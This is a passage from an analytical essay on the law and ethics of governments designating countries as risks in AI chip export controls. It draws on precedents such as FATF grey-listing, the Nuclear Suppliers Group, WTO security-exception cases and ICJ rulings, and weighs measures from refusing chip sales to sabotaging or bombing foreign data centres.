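The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) runs the nearest thing to a working system of conditional labels. Its roughly 40 members, mostly large economies, write standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. Reviewers grade countries on 40 recommendations and on 11 measures of whether their rules work in practice. Countries that do badly and agree to a plan of reform go on what is commonly called the grey list. The black list is for the most serious cases, which in 2025 were North Korea, Iran and Myanmar. The FATF asks governments to take countermeasures against North Korea and Iran, such as limiting financial dealings with them.

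South Africa's removal from the grey list shows how the procedure works:

1. In October 2021 reviewers reported that South Africa fell well short on 20 of the 40 recommendations, enough to start the listing process, and was weak on all 11 practical measures.
2. It had about a year to improve. Parliament passed two new laws at the end of 2022.
3. The FATF listed the country anyway in February 2023, because laws on paper did not prove enforcement, and the government accepted a plan with 22 items.
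4. By February 2025 two items remained. South Africa still had to show a lasting rise in investigations and prosecutions, one for complex money laundering and the other for terrorist financing.
5. In June 2025 the FATF judged the plan substantially complete. Inspectors visited in July to check, and in October the members took the country off the list.

South Africa had a plan for getting off the FATF's grey list, and it was removed after an inspection of its work. The countries that BIS named as diversion risks in November 2026 have no comparable plan. Grey-listing also has economic consequences, even though the FATF doesn't ask banks to apply extra checks to every customer from a listed country. Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold, economists at the International Monetary Fund, estimated in 2021 that listing reduces a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP.

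The Financial Action Task Force's grey-listing procedure is slow for AI. South Africa spent 32 months on the grey list. Scher and colleagues estimate that algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed to train a model of a given capability by a factor of three each year, which compounds to about 19 over 32 months. A limit on training compute in a country's reform plan could therefore be obsolete before inspectors arrived to check compliance.

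A country's power may also affect whether it is listed. The FATF has listed some of its own members, including Iceland and Turkey, but never one of the G7 countries that founded it. In 2016 its reviewers gave the United States the lowest possible grade for transparency about who owns companies. The FATF followed its criteria in not listing the country, because its other grades were good enough. Whether members would list the United States if it did meet the criteria is untested.

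Other governments can also keep applying the label after the FATF drops it. The United Arab Emirates left the grey list in February 2024, but the European Parliament then blocked its removal from the European Union's separate list, and the country stayed on that list until 2025.

### Nuclear suppliers

In 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The main exporters of nuclear technology, including the United States and the Soviet Union, responded by forming what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Since 1992 its members have agreed to sell reactors and fuel only to countries that put all their nuclear facilities under international inspection. This requirement doesn't apply to the five countries that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers.

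India never signed that treaty and kept its nuclear weapons. The suppliers still exempted it from the rule in 2008, after it promised to separate its civilian reactors from its military ones, open the civilian ones to inspectors and continue its halt on nuclear testing. The promises had some value, but the deciding factor was pressure from the United States, which wanted India as a partner. Pakistan, which also has nuclear weapons outside the treaty, asked for similar treatment and did not get it.

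Supporters credit these rules with keeping the number of nuclear states low. Scher and colleagues agree but note that India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea acquired nuclear weapons anyway. If a single superintelligence is as dangerous as they believe, four failures are too many, so their treaty goes beyond the suppliers' refusal to sell and provides for sabotage and force.

### Countries that cannot comply

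A country may face restrictions as a non-member because other countries won't let it join. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, but few governments recognise it as a state, so it can't join most treaties. Read literally, MIRI's draft would treat Taiwan as a non-member, and nobody could sell chipmaking machines to the main source of AI chips. Scher and colleagues propose copying the arrangement for nuclear inspections. Taiwan is also outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it allows international inspections under an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

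That solution depends on Taiwan's good relations with the United States and on China tolerating it. Iran or Cuba would be in a weaker position because American sanctions could prevent either from buying monitoring equipment or hiring foreign specialists. A judge might then cite the missing equipment as proof that the country had something to hide. An agreement could avoid this by exempting inspection equipment from sanctions and adopting the Montreal clause on non-members that follow the rules. It would then be much easier to blame a government that still refused inspectors.

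### What inspectors can find

A rule can separate compliant countries from others only if someone can detect breaches. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can easily find a data centre with 100,000 H100s and can probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and they expect detection to become quite difficult below 100. Their proposed treaty sets the limit at 16. Police powers, sales records and whistleblowers would help in a cooperative country, but not much in one whose government was hiding the chips.

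Better algorithms would make enforcement harder every year. If the compute needed for a given capability kept falling threefold a year, a limit of 16 H100s would have to shrink to less than one after three years, and inspectors would have to look for single chips. The draft therefore restricts AI research as well. It estimates that the leading companies employ around 5,000 researchers, few enough to keep track of. It expresses more concern about a handful of people developing a different kind of AI on ordinary computers, because such a small project would be hard to detect.

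Accusations would often rest on secret intelligence, and an innocent country might be unable to prove its innocence. Trade limits are a tolerable response to uncertain evidence because governments can reverse them. But the draft would also let a single member launch a missile strike, which is irreversible, before the council had looked at the evidence.

### When the strongest developers break the rule

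The countries most able to enforce an agreement are also the most likely to breach it. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models above their 10²⁴ limit in mid-2025, including DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss. Most small countries have never trained a model above that limit. The draft lets people keep using existing models but forbids large-scale further training, so the two countries that run the council would make nearly all the sacrifice.

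The United States and China would also be very hard to find in violation of the treaty, because the council acts by consensus. Either country could block a ruling against itself or a surprise inspection of one of its own sites. The draft compensates by having both countries run their own intelligence efforts and by allowing any member to attack a dangerous project. Between the two superpowers, the treaty would therefore work much like Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), with better information and agreed rules of conduct.

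### An adversary that has to sign

*Superintelligence Strategy* describes China both as a destination for smuggled chips and as a government that should guard its own chips against terrorists. The two roles are compatible. The United States helped Russia secure its nuclear material after the Soviet collapse, which made both countries safer.

An agreement to slow AI development needs China's participation. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, the most advanced Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, another developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years.

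In a September 2026 essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier", Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed three steps, according to the news agency ANI: independent evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination within the industry on the speed of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. American companies can bring in evaluators without China's cooperation, but slowing down would expose them to the six-month problem unless Chinese companies slowed down as well. Amodei had been a prominent advocate of denying China chips, and Scher and colleagues cite one of his earlier essays as an example of the plan to race ahead while slowing opponents.

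On 25 September, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel with China for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with a further exchange due by November, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China's statement called the dialogue an AI dialogue. The incident channel would be useful if one country's AI agents broke into the other's hospital computer systems and both governments had to work out quickly whether it was an attack. But the channel sets no limits on either country's AI, so neither has a rule to break. The day after the announcement, Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News.

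In mid-November, when the next exchange was due, BIS issued its rule against renting large amounts of compute to Chinese companies. A government can reasonably negotiate with a rival while denying it technology, as the United States did with the Soviet Union throughout the Cold War. But a serious agreement would require difficult concessions. Under MIRI's draft, exports of AI chips to China would have a presumption of approval, although the United States could still veto sales of chipmaking machines. Chinese inspectors would work in American data centres and approve medium-sized training runs.

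Even if China accepted inspectors, Chinese companies would face the same licence requirements as before unless the United States also changed its chip rules or lifted the arms embargo it imposed after the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989.

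## Whether such designations justify intervention

A government that designates a country usually presents the designation as a reason to act against that country. The action could range from refusing to sell a chip, which needs hardly any justification under international law, to bombing a data centre, which needs a great deal. None of the four claims about a country (that it is hostile, careless, leaky or in breach of an agreement) is enough by itself to justify an air strike.

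### Refusing to sell

The leading case on economic pressure between states is Nicaragua v. United States (1986), decided by the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the main court of the United Nations. The Reagan administration armed rebels against Nicaragua's left-wing government. It also stopped economic aid, cut the country's quota for selling sugar to the United States by 90% and finally banned trade. Nicaragua argued that the economic measures broke the rule of non-intervention, which forbids states to coerce one another over matters each may decide for itself, such as its political system. According to *Military and Paramilitary Activities (Nicaragua/United States of America)*, Nicaragua's lawyers conceded that some of the measures were lawful on their own but said that together they were a systematic violation.

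The judges rejected this in one sentence, with almost no reasoning, saying they could not regard these measures as a breach of customary law, which binds states even without a treaty. Elsewhere in the judgment, they said that a state need not keep trading with another longer than it sees fit, unless a treaty or other legal duty requires it.

Nicaragua and the United States had signed a treaty of friendship and commerce in 1956. According to the ICJ's summary, the judges held by 12 votes to three that the US embargo and attacks on Nicaraguan territory had broken it. The treaty allowed measures "necessary" to protect essential security interests, and Ronald Reagan had formally declared Nicaragua an extraordinary threat to national security. The judges decided for themselves whether the embargo was necessary, and found that it was not.

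The judgment means that the United States can generally refuse to sell Nvidia's AI chips to China without proving anything about China's army or laboratories. Lawyers call such an unfriendly but lawful act retorsion. A designation may be useful at home, where officials need authority under American law, but customary international law doesn't require one.

Treaties can still limit a refusal to export. Thailand, one of the five countries that BIS named as diversion risks in November 2026, has had a friendship treaty with the United States since the 1960s, which gives it an argument that Malaysia lacks. That argument might be weak, because such treaties usually contain security exceptions and a government can withdraw from them. In October 2018 the ICJ relied on a similar treaty from 1955 when it ordered the United States to ease sanctions on humanitarian goods and civil aviation for Iran.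 The Trump administration announced the same day that it was ending the treaty.

### The security exception in trade law

The United States, China and all five of the named countries belong to the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose rules generally forbid members to ban exports or to treat one member worse than another. Chip controls do both. The American defence therefore depends on Article XXI of the main trade agreement, which lets a government take any action "which it considers necessary" for its essential security interests. The action must also relate to nuclear materials or to goods that directly or indirectly supply a military establishment, or be taken in time of war or another "emergency in international relations". The WTO's agreement on services, which probably covers rented computing power, has a similar exception.

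For decades the United States maintained that each government alone decides whether the security exception applies. A WTO panel rejected that view in April 2019, in Russia – Traffic in Transit, a case Ukraine brought because Russia was blocking its goods on their way to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. The panel held that it could review whether an emergency existed, and described one as armed conflict, latent conflict, heightened tension or general instability around a state. Ordinary political or economic differences were not enough. A government must also state its security interest in good faith, and its measure must bear some plausible relation to the emergency, but the choice of measure is otherwise its own. Russia won because its relations with Ukraine since 2014 clearly amounted to an emergency.

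Later panels have been less willing to accept governments' use of the exception. In 2020 a panel accepted that Saudi Arabia faced an emergency after cutting ties with Qatar, but found that this did not explain its refusal to prosecute a pirate broadcaster. In December 2022, panels ruled against American tariffs on steel and aluminium, finding that a worldwide glut of metal was not an emergency. The same month, a panel ruled against an American requirement to label goods from Hong Kong as Chinese. It accepted that the United States had serious concerns about Beijing's crackdown there, but found that the situation was not grave enough to be an emergency, partly because the two sides kept trading.

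Chip controls fall between these cases. They have a much clearer military purpose than steel tariffs, and tension over Taiwan might count as an emergency. But Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026, which suggests that relations had not broken down. The heading on military supplies fits a sale to a Chinese defence institute far better than a sale to a Chinese online shop. A panel could reasonably decide either way, and would probably find the requirement for Brazil harder to connect to an emergency than the controls on China.

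No WTO panel has ruled on the US export controls of October 2022. China challenged them that December in case DS615, and the United States replied that the WTO cannot review questions of national security. China has apparently never requested a panel. It would gain little from winning, because the United States could appeal to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has had too few judges to hear cases since December 2019. Washington blocks new appointments, and it has already appealed the rulings on metals and Hong Kong to the same body. China may also prefer not to have a ruling that others could use against its own export controls.

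Brazil would face the same obstacle if it contested its listing. It could take the more modest step of asking BIS to change the rule, though BIS does not have to agree. Companies and governments can submit such requests until 19 January 2027, according to Exame's *Por que o Brasil entrou na lista dos EUA* (2026).

### Reaching companies abroad

The ICJ's reasoning about trade covers a government that controls what leaves its own territory. American chip rules also restrict a Taiwanese factory, a Malaysian data centre and its Chinese tenant. International law lets a state regulate conduct on its territory and by its nationals. Its power over foreigners acting in other countries is more limited and much more disputed.

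America's allies have objected to such rules before. In June 1982 the Reagan administration barred European companies that were American-owned or used American technology under licence from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. The European Community protested that the order broke international law and that goods have no nationality. A Dutch court told Sensor, the Dutch subsidiary of an American company, to deliver the equipment it had sold. Reagan withdrew the order that November. The United States claims much the same authority today under the foreign direct product rule, but the Dutch and Taiwanese governments mostly cooperate with the chip controls, which weakens the objection in their case.

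The American claim is weakest for Chinese chips. BIS first warned in May 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend processors anywhere in the world violated American rules. It soon softened the wording, according to Global Times' *China urges US to correct Huawei chip curbs* (2025). China's commerce ministry complained that Washington was interfering even with how Chinese companies used Chinese chips inside China. The complaint is fair, since the only American connection may be the software and machines used to make the chips. SHINE's *China calls US attempt to ban Chinese chips 'unilateral bullying and protectionism'* reports that the ministry also warned that anyone who helped carry out the American measures might be breaking Chinese law. A data centre in Johor with customers in both countries could then be unable to comply with both countries' laws.

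The best American reply is that a seller can attach conditions to a sale. An operator that buys Nvidia servers today knows that it may need a licence to rent them to a Chinese company, and it can buy something else. This answers most of the objection for new purchases, but it is a poor answer to operators that bought their servers when BIS's published advice was that renting out compute was not an export.

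Intervention is also easier to justify when the host government agrees to it. After the November rule, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said that his country does not enforce other states' export controls but will facilitate American checks on companies there, Head Topics reports. American officials had already inspected Megaspeed, the Singaporean company suspected of diverting chips, in June 2025. An inspection that Singapore permits does not violate its sovereignty, even if Singapore agreed mainly to keep its supply of chips.

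**American law.** It is also uncertain whether Congress gave BIS the power to issue the remote-access rule. WilmerHale points out that BIS had urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new authority. The House passed the bill in January 2026, but it has not become law. Ryan Fedasiuk of the Foundation for American Innovation supports the rule, but says in Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use* that Commerce Department lawyers concluded in the mid-2000s that the department lacked the power. Michael Lawler, the bill's sponsor, told Congress that existing controls on physical exports do not cover remote access, according to Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech*.

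BIS can answer that it is regulating goods, not a service. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets it control goods according to their end use, and under section 744.24 a supplier needs a licence for the chips because of what the data centre will do with them. This argument seems sound for a new shipment, but less convincing when an operator already has the chips and merely takes on another Chinese tenant, which BIS also treats as a transfer.

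Courts may never decide whether these designations justify export controls. Congress exempted decisions under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 from the Administrative Procedure Act, which companies normally use to challenge regulations. A company would therefore have to argue that the Bureau of Industry and Security had plainly exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. Exporters also have a reason not to sue the agency that decides their licence applications.

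### Sabotage and force

Cyberattacks and air strikes on a foreign data centre would normally be unlawful, so a government that carried them out would need a recognised legal justification. The main ones are countermeasures, necessity and self-defence.

A countermeasure is an otherwise unlawful act that a state takes to make another state stop breaking international law. Under rules that the UN's International Law Commission set out in 2001, the target must have wronged the responding state. The response must be proportionate, reversible where possible and free of force, and the responding state should normally demand compliance first. A country that trained a very large model in breach of a treaty might face countermeasures from the other members, but a country that never signed the treaty would break no obligation by training the same model. In the Nicaragua case, the judges said that no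 general rule limits a state's armaments unless that state has accepted the rule, and it is hard to see why the law would be stricter about AI.

A state may plead necessity even if the target has done nothing wrong, provided that breaking an obligation is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril and does not seriously harm another state's essential interests. A state that believes a careless laboratory abroad is about to lose control of a superintelligence would naturally make this plea. A court would want good evidence that the peril was imminent, and experts disagree about whether it is. Even a successful plea cannot excuse the use of force.

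The UN Charter allows force in self-defence only "if an armed attack occurs", though many governments accept that a state may act just before an attack. In 2012 Daniel Bethlehem, a former legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, proposed judging imminence partly by how probable and how large the attack would be, and by whether there would be another chance to stop it. That reading strengthens the case for force against a rival about to use AI for a devastating cyberattack. It helps much less against a rival that is only training a model, and hardly at all against a careless developer who means no harm. The claim that a country is an unsafe developer therefore leads to a plea of necessity, which excludes force, while self-defence requires a much more specific claim than that a government is hostile.

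Israel's attacks on nuclear reactors are the closest precedents for striking a data centre. In June 1981 Israel bombed the Osirak reactor in Iraq, saying that Iraq would use it to make nuclear weapons. The UN Security Council, including the United States, voted unanimously to condemn the attack. But few governments protested when Israel destroyed a reactor in Syria in 2007. The second case suggests that states sometimes tolerate a preventive strike, particularly if the target was secret and its owner has few allies. Tolerating a strike does not make it legal, however, and a Chinese data centre would be a very different target from a Syrian reactor.

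Covert sabotage is harder to classify. The MAIM proposal, in which great powers threaten to sabotage each other's most dangerous projects, relies heavily on it. France considers that a cyberattack can violate a state's sovereignty even if it causes no physical damage, while Britain has denied that there is a sovereignty rule separate from the bans on force and coercive intervention. On the British view, secretly corrupting a training run might be lawful if it involved neither. A government that adopted this view would have to accept that others could lawfully do the same to its own companies.

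The UN Security Council can authorise force even if no armed attack has occurred, provided it finds a threat to peace. But the United States and China each have a veto, so the Council could act against an AI project in Iran but not against one in California or Beijing.

### Alike in conduct, different in label

A lawful restriction can still be unfair. Critics who object to selectivity argue that if a country is restricted because of its conduct, other countries that behave the same way should be restricted too. They then point to countries that behave the same way and face no restrictions. If they are right on both points, conduct is not the real reason for the restriction.

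The objection is strong against the safety claim, since American developers had the worst recorded accidents of 2026 and no government put the United States on a list. It also has some force against the diversion claim. The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026) mentions a report that an earlier version of the November rule covered Norway and South Africa, neither of which is among the five countries BIS named. Asked to explain the choice, Fedasiuk called Brazil "the outlier" and suggested that its looser rules on disclosing company owners might be a concern. The criterion is sensible, but it is an outside expert's guess, and many other countries have loose disclosure rules.

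Selectivity matters much less for the claim that a country is an adversary. Hostility is a relation between two governments, so the United States can treat China as an adversary without treating every country with a similar army the same way. France also has nuclear weapons and capable AI developers, but it doesn't threaten Taiwan. This defence works only if the government admits that hostility is its reason. If it calls a country "unsafe" when it means "hostile", it gives people a reason to check its own record on safety.

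### Interested judges

A second complaint is that the United States has a conflict of interest because it decides which countries are dangerous, enforces the decision and profits from it. The US government is due 25% of the revenue from H200 sales to China. The exemption for American-owned data centres gives companies such as Amazon and Microsoft an advantage over Brazilian competitors. When the Bureau of Industry and Security announced easier sales to the United Arab Emirates, it also mentioned the country's promised investment in American data centres.

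A financial interest doesn't prove that a security judgment is wrong. Tech Times' *Trump and Xi Close Beijing Summit* (2026) reports that by mid-May 2026 Nvidia had not yet shipped any H200 chips to its ten approved Chinese buyers, so the money from those sales had not even arrived. But the interest does make the judgment less reliable as evidence for everyone else. An outsider who knows nothing about Megaspeed can learn more from an accusation that costs the accuser money than from one that brings customers to the accuser's own companies.

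A government may have to act even though it is an imperfect judge. No world court can order an inspection of a Chinese laboratory, the Security Council cannot act against its permanent members, and a government that waited for a neutral judge might wait until the harm was done. John Locke similarly argued in the seventeenth century that people without a common authority have to judge their own disputes. But he also thought self-love would make them judge badly, and he took this as a reason to set up a common judge as soon as possible. On that view, governments without a common judge may take provisional measures if they also make an honest effort to get them reviewed.

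Courts have corrected designations before. In January 2021 the Pentagon listed the phone maker Xiaomi as a Chinese military company, partly because of its plans to invest in 5G and AI and a Chinese state award to its founder. An American judge suspended the listing two months later because the evidence was weak, and the Pentagon dropped it. In 2008 the European Union's highest court annulled sanctions on a Saudi businessman, Yassin Kadi, because he had never seen the evidence against him. The sanctions had come from the UN Security Council's terrorism list, and the Council then appointed an ombudsperson to examine requests for removal.

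Both cases concerned a company or a person. Brazil can send comments to BIS, but it has no judge to ask for the evidence and no published standard to meet. Officials could fix this without giving up much, for instance by publishing how they measure diversion risk and reviewing each country every year. With open criteria, many of the complaints about selectivity and self-interest would be answered, and Thailand would know what to reform.

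### Security as a way of speaking

In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), the political scientists Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde argued that calling something a security issue is a political act. They called the process securitization. Someone with authority, such as a president, declares that something valuable, such as the nation, faces an existential threat, and claims the right to use exceptional measures. The attempt succeeds only if the relevant audience accepts the declaration and lets the government set aside its normal rules. They thought securitization should be rare, because treating an issue as an emergency removes it from ordinary debate about costs and alternatives.

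Parts of the November rule fit the theory well. BIS put the rule into force before collecting comments. Officials described rented computing power as a possible source of cyber-espionage, weapons and disinformation campaigns, according to Último Segundo. The relevant audience was Congress, where members of both parties wanted tougher controls.

Other facts fit less well, because the government has often treated chips as ordinary business. It has taken a share of sales to China and traded restrictions for rare earths. Global News reports that Trump said he understood both sides of an argument within his administration over Megaspeed, and suggested that the commerce secretary might have delayed restrictions to avoid a "blow up" with China. A government facing an existential threat would not delay its response for that reason. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* also reports that Trump suggested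 Nvidia's Blackwell chips could go to China in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced. If a chip is dangerous because of what it can compute, it will be just as dangerous then. His remark makes sense if the aim is to stay ahead, which is legitimate but does not amount to responding to an emergency.

Securitization theory explains how a threat becomes a priority, but leaves open whether the threat is real. The political theorist Rita Floyd tried to fill this gap in *The Morality of Security* (2019), arguing that exceptional measures can be just if, among other conditions, the threat objectively exists and the response is proportionate. Judging whether a case meets these conditions requires evidence. There is some evidence of the Chinese army's use of AI, though much of it is secret, but almost no public evidence that leaving Brazilian universities unlicensed is dangerous.

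### Outlaws and equals

The legal scholar Gerry Simpson placed the rogue-state label in a longer history in *Great Powers and Outlaw States* (2004). International law formally treats all states as equals, but Simpson argued that in practice it has also given a few great powers special privileges and states regarded as outlaws a lower status. In the nineteenth century, European governments refused full legal standing to countries that failed their "standard of civilisation", including China, where British and American residents answered to their own consuls instead of Chinese courts. Chinese officials have this history in mind when they complain about American "long-arm jurisdiction", and they know that their audience at home does too.

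Simpson distinguished between states' equality before a court, their equal say in making rules, and their equal right to exist under whatever government they choose. A refusal to sell chips to China affects none of these. Under the treaty that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has drafted to prevent superintelligence, states would lose their equal say in making rules, since the United States and China would set policy for everyone. Treating small pariah states as permanently ineligible for advanced chips comes closer to denying their equal right to exist, because such a state could qualify only by becoming a different kind of state.

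Defenders of unequal arrangements can point to cases where the inequality was useful. The Security Council gives five countries a veto, and they might not have joined the United Nations without one. An AI treaty that ignored the United States and China, which have most of the compute, would be useless. The inequality is easier to accept if the powerful countries bind themselves as well. Both would do so under MIRI's draft treaty, though either could block a ruling against itself.

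In *Rogues* (2003), the French philosopher Jacques Derrida argued that a sovereign state is one that can put itself above the law when it judges this necessary. He argued that the states powerful enough to denounce others as rogues do this most, and are therefore rogues too. Derrida concluded that there are in a sense only rogue states and no rogue states at all, because if every sovereign state is a rogue, the word no longer distinguishes some states from others.

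Derrida's argument is a good one against moral vanity but a poor guide to policy, because it leaves out the differences between states. Even if every state sometimes puts itself above the law, some do so more often and with more harm to others. Somebody deciding whether to sell a supercomputer to North Korea needs to know about those differences.

### Nationality and dependence

The moral objection to the headquarters rule is that people should not bear burdens for something they did not choose and cannot change. An engineer in Rangoon did not choose Burma's military government, but her start-up faces the same rule as a Chinese defence contractor when renting a large amount of compute. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) reminds suppliers to check for owners in the restricted countries. A cautious supplier may turn away a Berlin company with one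 Burmese shareholder to avoid the paperwork, even if the company needs no licence.

The law offers little protection to people who are treated differently because of their current nationality. In 2021 the International Court of Justice ruled, in a case between Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, that the treaty against racial discrimination does not cover such treatment.

Supporters can argue that a nationality rule is sometimes the only workable one. Chinese law can oblige any company in the country to help the intelligence services, so the risk does not depend on whether the company's founders are honest. Investigating every tenant individually would be slow, and tenants could easily deceive the investigators. This argument is strong where the government can command the company and would gain from doing so, as in China, but much weaker for Burma, which has no frontier laboratory.

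Dependence is a separate worry. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that two countries control about 90% of the computing power behind frontier AI, and they describe everyone else's access as a privilege that the producing state can withdraw within days. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a person is unfree if someone else can interfere in her life at will, even if that other person is kind and never does. On this view, a Malaysian data centre is unfree even if BIS approves every application it makes.

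Malaysia's reaction shows how little room a dependent country has to refuse. Its second finance minister said "we will comply", according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*, and the government promised to tell data centres not to serve companies that the US had blacklisted. The bank CIMB estimated that in the worst case the rule could take 0.19 percentage points off Malaysia's economic growth in 2027, which would be a modest loss nationally, though the companies concerned would lose heavily.

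The usual reply is that no state owes another its technology. China acts on this principle too. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that on 16 October 2026 Chinese ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, many in AI, to the country's list of restricted exports, and banning exports of 14 of them outright. Exporters had to start registering deals involving these technologies immediately, before the list was final.

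But the reply assumes that the buyer can go elsewhere. Friedrich Hayek, a defender of private property, thought that the owner of the only spring in an oasis could coerce people simply by setting terms for the water. The United States is not quite in that position, since Huawei also makes chips. But BIS warns foreign companies against using Huawei's chips as well, which goes beyond withholding American technology.

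### What governments argue

China answered the November rule within a day. Its foreign ministry called the rule "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" and accused Washington of stretching the idea of national security, according to Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips*. The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* reports that the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures but asked for talks. The ministry's spokesman also said the rule harms the international trading order and contradicts what the two presidents had agreed, according to Jornal do Comércio's *China ameaça retaliar se EUA restringirem acesso remoto a chips de IA* (2026).

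In these statements, China names no treaty that the United States has broken. In May 2025 its commerce ministry said that the guidance on Huawei's chips violated international law and deprived other countries of their right to develop advanced technology, but again it cited no specific rule. China's own conduct weakens its complaint about long-arm jurisdiction. In October 2025 it announced that foreign companies would need its permission to export goods made abroad if Chinese rare earths made up 0.1% or more of the goods' value. China suspended the measure under the trade truce, so it is unclear how strictly it would enforce it.

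Developing countries have opposed economic coercion in general at the United Nations for decades. In 1970 the General Assembly declared by consensus that no state may use economic measures to coerce another into giving up its sovereign rights. Since then it has regularly passed resolutions against unilateral economic measures aimed at developing countries. The United States votes against them, arguing that every state may choose its trading partners, and most European countries abstain.

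In December 2021 the UN General Assembly passed, by 78 votes to 53, a Chinese resolution urging governments to drop undue restrictions on technology exports to developing countries for peaceful purposes. Opponents replied that existing controls don't prevent peaceful trade and that weakening them would help weapons spread. In 2023 the Group of 77, which represents more than 130 developing countries, rejected "technological monopolies" at a summit in Havana. Neither text is binding, but they show that many governments regard access to technology as a matter of fairness as well as commerce.

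The close vote in 2021 showed that developing countries do not all agree. The United Arab Emirates has made its own deal with the United States, Singapore wants one, and the Trump administration wants India as an AI partner. A government that expects to get chips on good terms has less reason to push for a general right to them.

American officials rarely defend these controls by appealing to rights or international law. BIS presents its November remote-access rule as a way to stop companies from evading existing restrictions, and stresses that it still wants to promote legitimate sales. This defence is coherent for anyone who accepts that China is an adversary, but it doesn't explain why Brazilian officials should accept a licence requirement for companies with no Chinese customers.

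### From refusing a sale to stopping a project

The replies to the critics support some measures much better than others. The table lists what a government would have to show for each measure.

| Measure | Effect on the target | What a government would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing to sell its own chips | Withholds help | Very little, unless a treaty or trade rule applies |
| Restricting foreign factories and data centres | Limits dealings between other people | A real connection to its own technology, or the host country's consent |
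| Limiting imports from a country that tolerates evasion | Penalises the country to change its policy | That the government tolerates the evasion, and that trade rules allow the penalty |
| Sabotaging a data centre without force | Damages someone else's project | An earlier breach by that country, or a grave and imminent peril with no other remedy |
| Bombing a data centre | Destroys property and may kill people | An armed attack that has begun or is about to, or approval by the Security Council |

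The argument that no state owes another its technology applies to the first row and part of the second. It does not apply to a data centre that a Chinese company built with Chinese chips, because nobody is asking the United States for anything. Nor does it apply to the third row, although the November rule threatens the limits in that row. Blocking imports of Brazilian coffee would be meant to change the Brazilian government's behaviour, since it would not protect American chips. That might still be lawful, given how much economic pressure the judges accepted in the Nicaragua case, but the United States would have to defend it as pressure.

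Harm that crosses borders gives other countries a better claim to interfere. In the Trail Smelter arbitration, which ended in 1941, fumes from a Canadian smelter had damaged farms and forests in Washington State. The tribunal held that no state may let people use its territory to cause serious harm of this kind in another. It ordered Canada to pay compensation and limited the smelter's emissions. Any country, including the United States, could face a similar argument if its laboratories release AI agents that break into foreign hospitals.

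A state with a legitimate grievance can still act unlawfully in pursuing it. In 1946 mines in Albanian waters killed more than 40 British sailors, and the Royal Navy later swept those waters for mines to collect evidence, without Albania's permission. In 1949 the ICJ held Albania responsible for the deaths because it had failed to warn the ships. The court also found that the minesweeping had violated Albania's sovereignty, and it rejected self-help as a defence.

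The argument that imperfect judges may have to act is also weaker for harsher measures. If BIS wrongly refuses a licence to a university in São Paulo, the university loses time and money, but BIS can grant the licence the next year. If a government bombs a data centre and later learns that it was used for weather forecasting, it cannot undo the deaths of the staff. An attack on a Chinese or American site could also start a war between nuclear powers. Someone who thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone may accept even that risk, but their case for attacking then rests on that prediction, and designating the country doesn't strengthen it.

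Of the four claims, only non-compliance can justify lawful measures beyond a refusal to deal, because it allows proportionate and peaceful countermeasures against a state that broke an agreement. The state must have joined that agreement, and no country has yet joined one that limits AI development.
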